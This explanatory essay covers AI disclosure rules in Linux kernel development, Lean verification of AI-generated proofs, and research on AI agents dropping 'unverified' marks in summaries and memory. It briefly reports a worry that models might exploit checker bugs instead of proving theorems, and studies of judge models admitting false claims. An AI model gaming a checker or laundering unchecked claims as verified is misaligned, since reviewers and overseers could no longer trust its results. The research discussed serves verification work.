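The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* does not allow AI tools to sign off on patches, because only humans "can legally certify" the certificate of origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure that it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. A program can't be held to a legal promise, so its sign-off wouldn't identify anyone who could answer for the code.

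The maintainers shortened the tag in the summer of 2026. Christian Brauner's July patch replaced the tool and version with "LLM", for large language model. He argued that naming a product gave its maker free advertising and gave maintainers little or no useful information. Omitting the tool and version is more reasonable for code than for an intelligence report, because a reviewer can read the code. But if one version of a model turned out to make a characteristic mistake, "LLM" would not help anyone find the patches made with that version.

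In October the maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and by early November the requirement was gone from the official documentation. The ban on AI sign-offs, the list of human duties and separate guidance on generated content remain. Under that guidance, as Laurent Pinchart (2026) pointed out on the kernel's mailing list, contributors are asked to disclose their use of code-generation tools. They no longer have a standard line for doing so.

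The current page also requires AI assistants to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, and then build and test it. An assistant must explicitly state which of these steps it couldn't do, because maintainers waste time on unverified reports and untested fixes. It must leave the result for a person to review and may not send anything itself. The rules no longer require a permanent mark of AI origin, but they still require assistants to disclose missing checks.

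### Why the maintainers dropped the tag

LWN found the tag on only 31 commits in version 7.0. In July, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of version 7.2, about 5% of the total. In version 7.3, 1,884 of 18,533 commits had the tag, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The increase could mean that more people used AI, that more of them declared it, or both.

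Nobody knows how many patches should have had the tag. At the October meeting of about 30 maintainers in Prague, Dave Airlie guessed that 90% of contributors use language models, but they may not use them for every patch. Suppose AI helps with 450 of every 1,000 patches and contributors tag 100 of those 450. Then 350 of the 900 untagged patches had AI help, which is about 39%, compared with 45% of all patches.

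Some contributors had never read the rule, while others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Corbet wrote in July that a rule everybody ignores "is less than useful", and told the Prague meeting that the project should enforce the rule or drop it.

Enforcement would have been difficult. Vlastimil Babka, who works on the kernel's memory management, pointed out that people can deny using AI even when a patch shows many signs of it, and that there is no definite proof. He thought this had probably already happened in his area. Maintainers could still have rejected patches whose authors could not explain them, but that does not require a tag.

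Jeff Layton, who proposed abolishing the tag in July, also objected that nobody had said what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, answered that he wanted a "signal" that someone had used a language model, and that the project should get people to follow the rule. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the guidance on generated content lets maintainers ask for extra testing, give a patch lower priority or reject it. They can hardly do so if they don't know which patches the guidance applies to. But a contributor who expects lower priority has a reason to leave the tag off. By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

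Pinchart still wanted the project to set clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied on 13 October that Pinchart should give up compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, and write in assembly language. He meant that developers should understand their code, whichever tools they use. Levin had earlier described a language model as the next generation of "fancy compiler".

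The comparison is weakest when the model does the most, because a compiler translates code that a developer has already worked out, whereas a language model can produce the whole method from a one-sentence request. Steven Rostedt, another maintainer, had suggested in 2025 that contributors should disclose AI help when AI creates an algorithm for them, but not when a tool only completes a line. Torvalds could answer that he expects contributors to understand their code in both cases. But a reviewer can't see whether the author understood the patch, and under Rostedt's rule, reviewers would at least know which patches to ask about.

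The Prague meeting settled on a compromise that dated from the first discussions. In a July 2025 thread about a proposed disclosure tag, Konstantin Ryabitsev had argued that details of AI use belong in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Layton made the same suggestion a year later, because a cover letter has room to explain how the author used the model. A tag looks the same whether AI wrote the whole patch or only translated its description.

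Reviewers see the disclosure when they need it, but Git doesn't store the cover letter, so the disclosure isn't kept in the Git history when a maintainer applies the patch. Someone who investigates a fault years later has to find the original email in the mailing-list archive. Some commits include the email's identifier, which makes it easy to find. Otherwise, the investigator has to search the archive.

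LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will now be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. The loss is real but limited, since about 90% of recent patches had no tag anyway. Even with incomplete tags, anyone could have used the Fixes lines to compare roughly how many tagged and untagged commits later needed repair, but the result would have been hard to interpret because the untagged commits included so much undeclared AI work.

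### QEMU's ban

Most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI-written contributions, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Contributors to QEMU, a program that lets one type of computer run software made for another, sign the same certificate of origin as Linux kernel contributors. In June 2025, QEMU's maintainers adopted a policy of declining any contribution they believed contained AI-generated content. They reasoned that the copyright status of such content was unsettled, so contributors could not be sure they had the right to submit it.

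The two projects disagree about what a person can honestly certify. The kernel project lets each signer decide, while QEMU decided for everyone by banning AI code. A ban is simpler for reviewers and keeps out AI code from people who follow the rules. But it is no easier to enforce than the kernel's tag, and it gives contributors a stronger reason to hide their use of AI, because declaring it means rejection.

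### What a Reviewed-by line leaves out

By adding her name, Mei states that she reviewed the patch on technical grounds, sent her concerns to Ana and was satisfied with the answers. She also states that she believes the patch is worthwhile and "free of known issues" that would be reasons to leave it out. She does not guarantee that it works, and the documentation calls her endorsement "a statement of opinion".

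This is clearer than the word "review" alone, but it doesn't show how carefully Mei read the patch. The phrase "known issues" makes the statement easier to sign after a quick look, because someone who reads less will know of fewer problems. Brauner's patch to shorten the AI tag added two lines of documentation and removed six, and three people put Reviewed-by on it. Three reviewers of a 5,000-line driver would add the same tags, though they would have had far more chances to miss something.

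Maintainers partly make up for this by knowing the reviewers. According to the documentation, a Reviewed-by line helps a patch more if it comes from someone known to understand the subject and review thoroughly. That reputation resembles the letter in an Admiralty grade, but nobody records it, so an outsider sees only a name. The outsider can look up the discussion in the public archive, where detailed questions from Mei would be good evidence that she read the code closely. A lack of questions could mean either a clean patch or a careless reviewer.

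AI tools are also making it harder to know who has read the code. Posch reports that the project has introduced a review bot called Sashiko and that developers have secured a budget for Meta's language models. They run several models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This may well find bugs that people miss. The page on AI assistants says they must not add Signed-off-by but doesn't mention Reviewed-by, and a person who adds Reviewed-by after reading only the bot's report would leave the same line as someone who had read all the code.

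Torvalds's own work shows why a separate reader is still useful. On the day he answered Pinchart, he submitted ten patches meant to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the code and tests and reviewed the result under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act in an unlucky order. People also write race conditions without AI, so this isn't evidence that Claude did worse than a person would have. But Torvalds missed the fault even though he knows the kernel better than almost anyone, and being open about using AI didn't reveal it either.

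A reviewer could make the record more useful by adding a few words about what she did. In July one developer suggested such notes for the Assisted-by tag, such as "translate commit message" or "generate some test cases". Mei could write "read all of it, did not run it" after her name. She might exaggerate, but if the thermometer failed again, the maintainers would know that she had not tested it and that Ben's test was the only one on record.

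## Computer-checked proofs of AI mathematics

A Reviewed-by line is only as reliable as the reviewer's reading. Mathematicians can sometimes be more certain of a proof if they write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof passes, it hardly matters whether a professor or an AI system wrote it. People still have to find out exactly what the computer checked and whether the result is new.

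### A proof with a gap in it

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's rules. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". A model can try many bad ideas because the kernel will reject any invalid proof.

Someone who hasn't finished a proof can write "sorry" in place of the missing part. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean, demonstrates this with a theorem that 2 equals 2. In this example, the gap is in the second line:

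```
theorem small : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl
theorem large : 17 * 23 = 391 := by sorry
theorem both : 2 + 2 = 4 ∧ 17 * 23 = 391 := ⟨small, large⟩
```

Each line has a name, a statement and, after ":=", a proof. "rfl" makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. The third line joins the first two with ∧, which means "and". That line doesn't contain "sorry", so someone who read only that line would think the theorem was proved.

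The command "#print axioms both" corrects that impression. Axioms are the assumptions a proof starts from, and the command lists every one that a theorem depends on, whether directly or through any number of other theorems. For "both" it prints "sorryAx", which is Lean's name for a gap. Replacing "sorry" with "rfl" and recompiling the file removes the warning from "large" and "both".

In Lean, "sorry" is like the entry "none" in a record of checks, except that it carries over to everything built on the unchecked claim. A Lean user can check for such a claim by running a command, without having to remember a separate notice as analysts did in 2002 with the Iraqi fabricator.

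According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a finished proof should rely on no axioms beyond three standard ones. One of these allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. The guide also says the code should be in a project that fixes the versions of Lean and its libraries, because a proof that compiles today may not compile with next month's release.

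### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

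None of the three had Lean code, though about 45% of the manuscripts did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI had warned readers about the rest in its notes, which say that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release.

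The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean code prevents errors, since all three resulted from one mistake and 55% of all the manuscripts had no code. The better reason to trust the code is that Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, such as one that needs a plus where the previous line gives a minus.

Proofs by people have the same kind of errors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom Math, a startup, found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while its AI was formalising the proof of a famous classification theorem, or translating it into code that a computer can check. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. He then had to repair the argument, which grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal proof confirmed it only in November 2026. By contrast, some of the OpenAI model's theorems had formal proofs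 on the day they came out.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* counts 290 theorems with code in the OpenAI release, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, not that it proved the main theorem.

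*OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge on whole families of related manuscripts. Its section on theoretical computer science has 73 papers in 40 families. The badge helps readers find code, but it doesn't show which claims the code covers.

### What the formal statement says

Even when the code covers the main theorem, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the paper says in words. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0.

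That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author would soon wonder why. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose the author had written "for all natural numbers a below 0". There are no such numbers, so the statement is true whatever follows, and the kernel would accept a very short proof. The theorem could still be named FermatsLastTheorem, since Lean lets people choose any name.

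A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two versions quickly. The comparison is harder when the statement uses concepts missing from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts check the definitions. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of extra code before anyone could start on a proof.

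The statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof. The theorem classifies groups, and if its list had left out a real one, the theorem would normally be false and the proof would have failed.

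In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but fear that formalising everything as quickly as possible would do "lasting damage". Faulty definitions could cause such damage. If a shared library defines a concept slightly wrongly, every theorem that uses it changes meaning, and `#print axioms` won't reveal the problem because a definition isn't an axiom.

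Companies sometimes also use AI to compare the Lean proof with the printed one. In October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper, in which the company discloses that AI models made this comparison and that other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. This doesn't affect the kernel's check of the Lean proof, but copies of one model don't provide an independent check that it matches the printed version.

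Novaknown also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. "Verified in Lean" would be an accurate entry for both papers but would omit both facts. A fuller entry would include the exact theorem in the code and the name of whoever compared it with the paper's text.

### A day of checks on the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, about where a certain function equals zero, has close links to how prime numbers are spread out, and was probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, using four criteria from the Xena post:

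| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

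People had done their main part of this work before the proof existed, by agreeing on a formal statement. Rute (2025) describes the appeal of keeping the statements of open problems in separate files, which let anyone see immediately whether the code of a proposed solution changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms.

Compiling a proof can also be an obstacle. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author told Anthropic that no verdict was possible yet, and compiled the code only after the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

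The table includes the last question because the kernel is also software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He hasn't seen a model try this without being asked to. Running several separately written checkers is still sensible, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

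Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of his checks while they were still running. These are four of the entries in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Checker | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche, current version | Accepts | Finished at 21:19 after 3 minutes 15 seconds |
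| Lean's own kernel, on the exported proof | Running | No verdict yet |
| con-leche, older version | Declined | Can't handle one construction in the proof |
| lean4lean, version supplied with Lean 4.36 | Not applicable | Can't read the older core library |

Sutherland's record of verification status is unusually good. He keeps the "declined" row and explains why "declined" does not mean "rejected". He also reports that five of the proof's 175,187 modules timed out in one checker and passed when he raised the time limit.

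Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, but readers don't have to take the results on trust. They can download the exported proof, compare its hash with the published one, and run con-leche on it themselves, which takes under four minutes on a large computer.

### Who did what on the 3SUM paper

A proof's origin is worth recording even when the proof is certain. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and a standard hypothesis in computer science was that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis covered finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps.

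Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms whose running times have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, respectively. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps. But researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments now give faster methods for the same problems.

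The paper's first page states that Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and they take full responsibility for the paper. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, whose kernel checks every proof the same way, no matter who submits it.

Vassilevska Williams has since described the changes in more detail. Claude's proof gave only a randomized algorithm, so she and Alman produced a deterministic one. Claude also reinvented existing work it could have cited, left out many earlier papers, and wrote a proof that non-experts couldn't read. Most of the repairs didn't affect whether the theorem was true, but without them few people could have learned anything from the proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) has already followed.

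She also looked into where the idea might have come from. One of her students, Shyan Akmal, had written notes on the same approach by March 2023, but the two of them had tried it on the wrong formulas. She gave the notes and two published papers to two public Claude models, and each refuted a related set of conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three tries. She concluded that her group could have reached the result with about an hour of Claude's work.

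The experiment was small, with one run per model in the version with notes, and she already knew the approach would work. It also can't show how Anthropic's internal model arrived at the idea. Still, it points to a gap in what Lean records, since "#print axioms" lists a theorem's assumptions but not the people whose work suggested the proof.

Mathematicians care about this kind of provenance. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, 2026) covers a dispute that August over academic norms. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the usual standards for mathematicians. The critic Fournier-Facio replied that OpenAI "should be held to the same academic standards that we are". A Lean proof would not have addressed his objection, because it concerned academic standards rather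 than correctness.

The preprint server Hexagon labels human understanding separately. Its page for Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The second label matters to anyone who wants to build on the proof, because they may need someone to explain it.

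### Correct results that weren't new

Thomas Bloom's website lists hundreds of problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, and notes whether each is open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that the model had instead found existing papers. Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged the mistake.

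Lean couldn't have caught this error, since a solution that has already been published can still be valid. Bloom used "open" for problems that he didn't know to be solved, but OpenAI presented them as problems that nobody had solved. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that Bloom hadn't known about.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, now hosts public tables of AI contributions to Erdős problems. The tables list AI-generated proofs separately from literature searches and formalisations of existing proofs. Under that system, the October results would count as successful literature searches.

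"Correct" and "new" need separate entries because they rest on different evidence. Anyone can rerun a Lean proof and get the same result. A claim of novelty depends on a search that found no earlier solution, and an old paper in an obscure journal can disprove it years later. It is safer to record who searched, where and when, as in "no earlier solution found in two databases, 14 October", than to write "new".

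### Claims without a checker

Some organisations can use Lean outside pure mathematics. According to Lean's website, a Microsoft project uses it to verify cryptographic software, where engineers can state exactly what the program should do. Lean can't check most claims in reports this way, because they depend on observations of the world that somebody has to make, whereas a proof contains everything needed to check it.

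Lean could confirm that the town library's twelve monthly totals add up to 41,187 visits, but someone would have to count visitors in person to find out whether the door counter worked in August.

Many claims are also too vague to formalise. Before a computer could check that a powder's water content "shows no upward trend", the laboratory would have to decide how many measurements to include and how large a rise counts as a trend. This may be worthwhile for a medicine, but nobody will do it for every sentence in a budget report. And if the laboratory defines "trend" badly, the claim could pass the check and still mislead, as a proved theorem can when its formal statement is wrong.

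An organisation can still copy the way Lean tracks gaps. Suppose the library cites its unchecked card figure when it asks the council for a second branch. If the library's software links the request to the figure, it can show "card figure: not checked" on the request as well, and remove the warning once a clerk has compared the figure with the membership list. Lean can recompute a theorem's assumptions at any time, but this method works only while people keep the links, and a councillor who summarises the request in an email can easily leave the warning out.

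## How "unverified" marks disappear when AI agents summarise and store notes

AI systems now also summarise documents like the library's request, sometimes several times before anyone acts on them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. Companies often connect several agents so that each works from text another has written. Suppose four of them handle the request for a second branch:

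| Agent | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Writer | "One resident in three holds a library card (UNVERIFIED, the director's estimate)." |
| Summariser | "According to the director, one resident in three holds a card." |
| Memory | "Card ownership: 1 in 3 residents." |
| Form-filler | Enters 33% in a grant application |

The memory agent keeps its notes short because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and processing more text costs more. None of the agents has changed the figure much, but the "unverified" mark is gone. The summary still names the director, so a careful reader might ask how she knows. The memory note leaves her out, so the form-filler can't tell whether the figure is an estimate or a count.

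### Hu's audit of summaries and memory notes

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often "unverified" marks disappear when small language models summarise texts or compress them into memory notes. Each original text contained a claim, explicitly marked "unverified", that somebody had authorised an action. Hu sampled 60 summaries, 12 from each of five models, and 250 memory notes, 50 from each of five models.

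Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rated the results without knowing which model had written them. They chose "preserved" if a later reader would see that nobody had verified the claim, "weakened" if only the source's name or a mild request to confirm remained, and "lost" if the text presented the claim as fact. A fourth label covered texts that dropped the claim altogether.

The mark was lost outright in 10% to 13% of the summaries, depending on the rater, and in 36% to 90% of the memory notes, depending on the model:

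| Model | Summaries that lost the mark | Memory notes that lost the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 of 12 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 12 | Not in the sample |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Not in the sample | 44% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All of these models are small by current standards, and the smallest produced nearly all the losses in the summaries. But size doesn't explain the losses in the memory notes. Llama-3.1-8B lost no marks when it summarised and 90% when it compressed, so it was evidently able to keep them. Pressure to be brief is the likelier cause, although the two tasks also used different instructions and examples.

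No person checked the ratings, so they call for some caution. The two raters agreed on 56 of the 60 summaries and about 93% of the memory notes. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had earlier rated 75% of the same summaries as having lost the mark, about six times as many. Hu discarded its ratings because it counted summaries as losses even when both stronger models found a clear warning in them. Discarding them seems right, but a few dozen ratings by people would have made the case stronger. Searching for the word "UNVERIFIED" would also have exaggerated the losses, since some notes expressed the same warning in other words.

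A summary can keep a caveat but separate it from the claim it qualifies. One summary ended, "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." It keeps nearly all the original words, but the claim now reads as settled, and the second sentence could mean either that nobody has checked the claim or that no checking service was running. A program that counts the warnings kept in summaries would still count this one as kept.

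Hu found that models acting on a note were generally much more likely to accept a claim once its "unverified" mark was gone. The label "requester-reported", which names the source, reduced acceptance less than "UNVERIFIED" did, and barely reduced it for Qwen2.5-14B. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) similarly reports that most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement of fact. A model may therefore accept a figure introduced with "according to the director" even if nobody has checked it.

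Kwon also tested two actual memory products, mem0 and LangMem. In a small set of invented conversations, both rewrote every tentative remark as fact, while a store that kept the remarks word for word left them tentative. The losses in Hu's memory notes are therefore unlikely to be caused only by the laboratory set-up.

### Larger models and ordinary hedges

Most uncertain claims are marked only by a word such as "may" or "suggests", not by a label such as "UNVERIFIED". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the model's version presented the disease as the explanation. The researchers used another model to compare how certain the original and reworded versions sounded. Its judgements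 matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical person's did, though the people often disagreed with each other.

The largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the same problem, changing how certain findings sounded in 46% to 70% of cases when they rewrote them as news. Google's model mostly made findings sound more certain, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more often made them sound less certain. Journalists' reports of the same findings changed the level of certainty in about 24% of cases, but the journalists had other aims and more information, so the comparison is only rough.

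An explicit instruction to preserve certainty, combined with two other instructions about accuracy, lowered the share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty only from 51% to 40%. The remaining changes were about equally split between increases and decreases, so they roughly cancelled out on average, but individual sentences were still misstated. These results don't show how often a large model would drop an explicit "unverified" mark, which is harder to overlook than "may".

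### What several handoffs can do

Even a modest loss rate matters in a long chain. Suppose each handoff independently removes 12% of the remaining "unverified" marks. After five handoffs, 53% (0.88^5) would survive. With one summary at that rate and one memory note that loses 60%, only 35% would survive, so a single bad step can remove more marks than five fairly good ones.

The assumption that losses at each handoff are independent is doubtful. If every summariser dropped the same 12% of marks because of their wording and kept the rest, all the losses would come at the first handoff and 88% of the marks would survive all five. Belem and colleagues had models reword their own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. For radiology sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% more certain after one round and 40% after five. That share would have reached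 about 67% if the changes had been independent and continued at the same rate, and would have stayed at 20% if only a fixed group of sentences had been vulnerable.

Chains that mix models may preserve the meaning of claims less well than chains that use one model. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that lacked enough evidence through five agents as plain text. When one small model did all five steps, 63% of the claims still meant the same at the end, compared with 31% when five different models did them. But the largest drop in the mixed chain, from 79% to 42%, came when Mistral 7B took over at the fourth step, so one weak model may have caused most of the loss. Cao and Dou kept the models in the same order throughout.

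The agents' instructions may also have contributed. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary", although it had nothing to verify the claim against. Real instructions can contain the same mistake, and an agent that follows them may add the word "verified" to a claim that nobody has checked.

### Observers, computations and generators

A claim can also gain credibility without losing any words. When an agent calls a tool, the surrounding software usually passes the answer back as an observation. Many systems treat the answer the same way whether it came from a database or another language model. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use the term "semantic laundering" to describe how a weakly supported claim gains the status of an observation by passing through an interface that the system trusts.

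Their account starts from warrant, which they define as the observations behind a claim together with the valid inferences that lead from those observations to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule of inference that somebody has validated, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Sending a claim through a tool does neither by itself. They therefore sort tools into three classes:

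| Class | What the tool does | Library example | Can its answer count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reads the state of the world | Counts the names on the membership list | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms observations by fixed rules | Divides that count by the town's population | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new statements | Asks a language model what share of residents hold cards | No |

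Suppose the writing agent queries an "expert" tool, which is another language model, to check the one-in-three figure. The tool returns that the figure is reasonable, and the software files this reply as evidence and changes the claim's status to "validated". Nobody has opened the membership list, so the claim's only support is the second model's reply.

Romanchuk and Bondar prove that a system can't rule out such circles if it treats all statements as the same type, accepts any tool's answer as an observation, and lets models' statements affect a claim's status. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from these conditions, and the paper offers no measurements. They limit the result to systems that meet the conditions, but argue that common agent software does. In their view, a better model wouldn't help, because even an ideal one would produce statements and not observations.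 The remedy is to label each tool with its class and keep generators' answers out of the evidence.

The weak point of the scheme is the observer class. Romanchuk and Bondar give database queries as an example, but an agent's memory is often a database too. If it contains the note "Card ownership: 1 in 3 residents", a query will return the director's guess from what looks like an observer. The label therefore has to reflect where each entry originally came from. Romanchuk and Bondar accept the general point, since they argue that warrant depends on a claim's content and not on the channel that delivered it.

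### Whether a second model adds anything

Their claim that a second model adds no warrant is too strong if it means that the model's answer is worthless. Suppose a company has 1,000 draft claims, of which 800 are true, and past tests show that a second model flags 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones. The model passes 720 true claims and 60 false ones, so about 92% of the claims it passes are true, compared with 80% before. The check involves no new observation of the claims' subjects, but it gives the company a test result with known error rates, as an imperfect instrument does.

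The benefit depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer. If it objects to only 20% of the writer's false claims, it passes 160 of them, and 82% of the claims it passes are true, which is almost no improvement.

Studies of "judges", language models that grade other models' answers, suggest that shared mistakes are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

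n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using models from different developers did not remove the overlap in their errors.

Using judges from different model families can reduce the correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for products sold online, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still outperformed every individual member, which suggests that extra models help even when their errors are correlated.

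Romanchuk and Bondar's view is better supported when the checker has no access to the facts. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), teams of six agents shared a memory, and a model decided which claims to admit. The researchers had invented all the facts, so no model could know them from training. Llama-3.1-8B admitted about 32% of both the false and the true claims. Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones, so its approval was, if anything, slight evidence against a claim.

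Once a false claim was in the memory and nothing there contradicted it, a model that answered from the memory repeated it 97% to 99% of the time. A rule that admitted only recent, uncontradicted claims with an authoritative type of source worked better than the judges. It let in 12% to 16% of the false claims and, for three of the four models tested, 35% to 48% of the true ones. The rule resembles sorting tools by class and has the same weakness, because it relies on the label and so lets in any false claim with an authoritative one.

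A useful record would therefore say what the second model looked at. "Model B read the sentence and found no errors" is weak support for the card figure, much weaker than "Model B counted 9,300 names on the membership list", which a clerk can check by repeating the count.

### Keeping the mark outside the prose

One fix is to give the status its own field instead of leaving it in a sentence. Cao and Dou repeated their test with a record that listed each claim's support status, source, evidence and history. With one model doing all five steps, 97% of the claims kept their meaning, up from 63%. Some of that improvement may have come from the format, because an agent that has to fill in a field for the claim may copy the claim.

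The records themselves were preserved less reliably. At each step, between 84% and 94% of the outputs returned every part of the record intact. Cao and Dou scored each step separately, but if the failures were independent, only about 60% of claims would have a complete record at all five steps.

Hu also tried different formats by passing 40 marked claims through one summary. These are the shares in which the status survived and stayed with its claim, with a range where the two raters differed:

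| Format of the mark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 100% | 20–25% |
| Separate status field | 10% | 85–88% |
| Tags in brackets | 23–35% | 35–42% |

The best format for one model was the worst, or close to the worst, for the other, so a company could lose most of its marks just by changing models. Hu recommends attaching the status to each claim in a field separate from the text, but did not build such a system. The field is safe only if the model can't rewrite it, so an ordinary program could copy it unchanged from one agent to the next. The program would still need a rule for summaries that merge a checked claim with an unchecked one. Lean's rule for gaps in proofs would work here, and the merged sentence would count as unchecked until somebody checks both parts.

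### Typed memory

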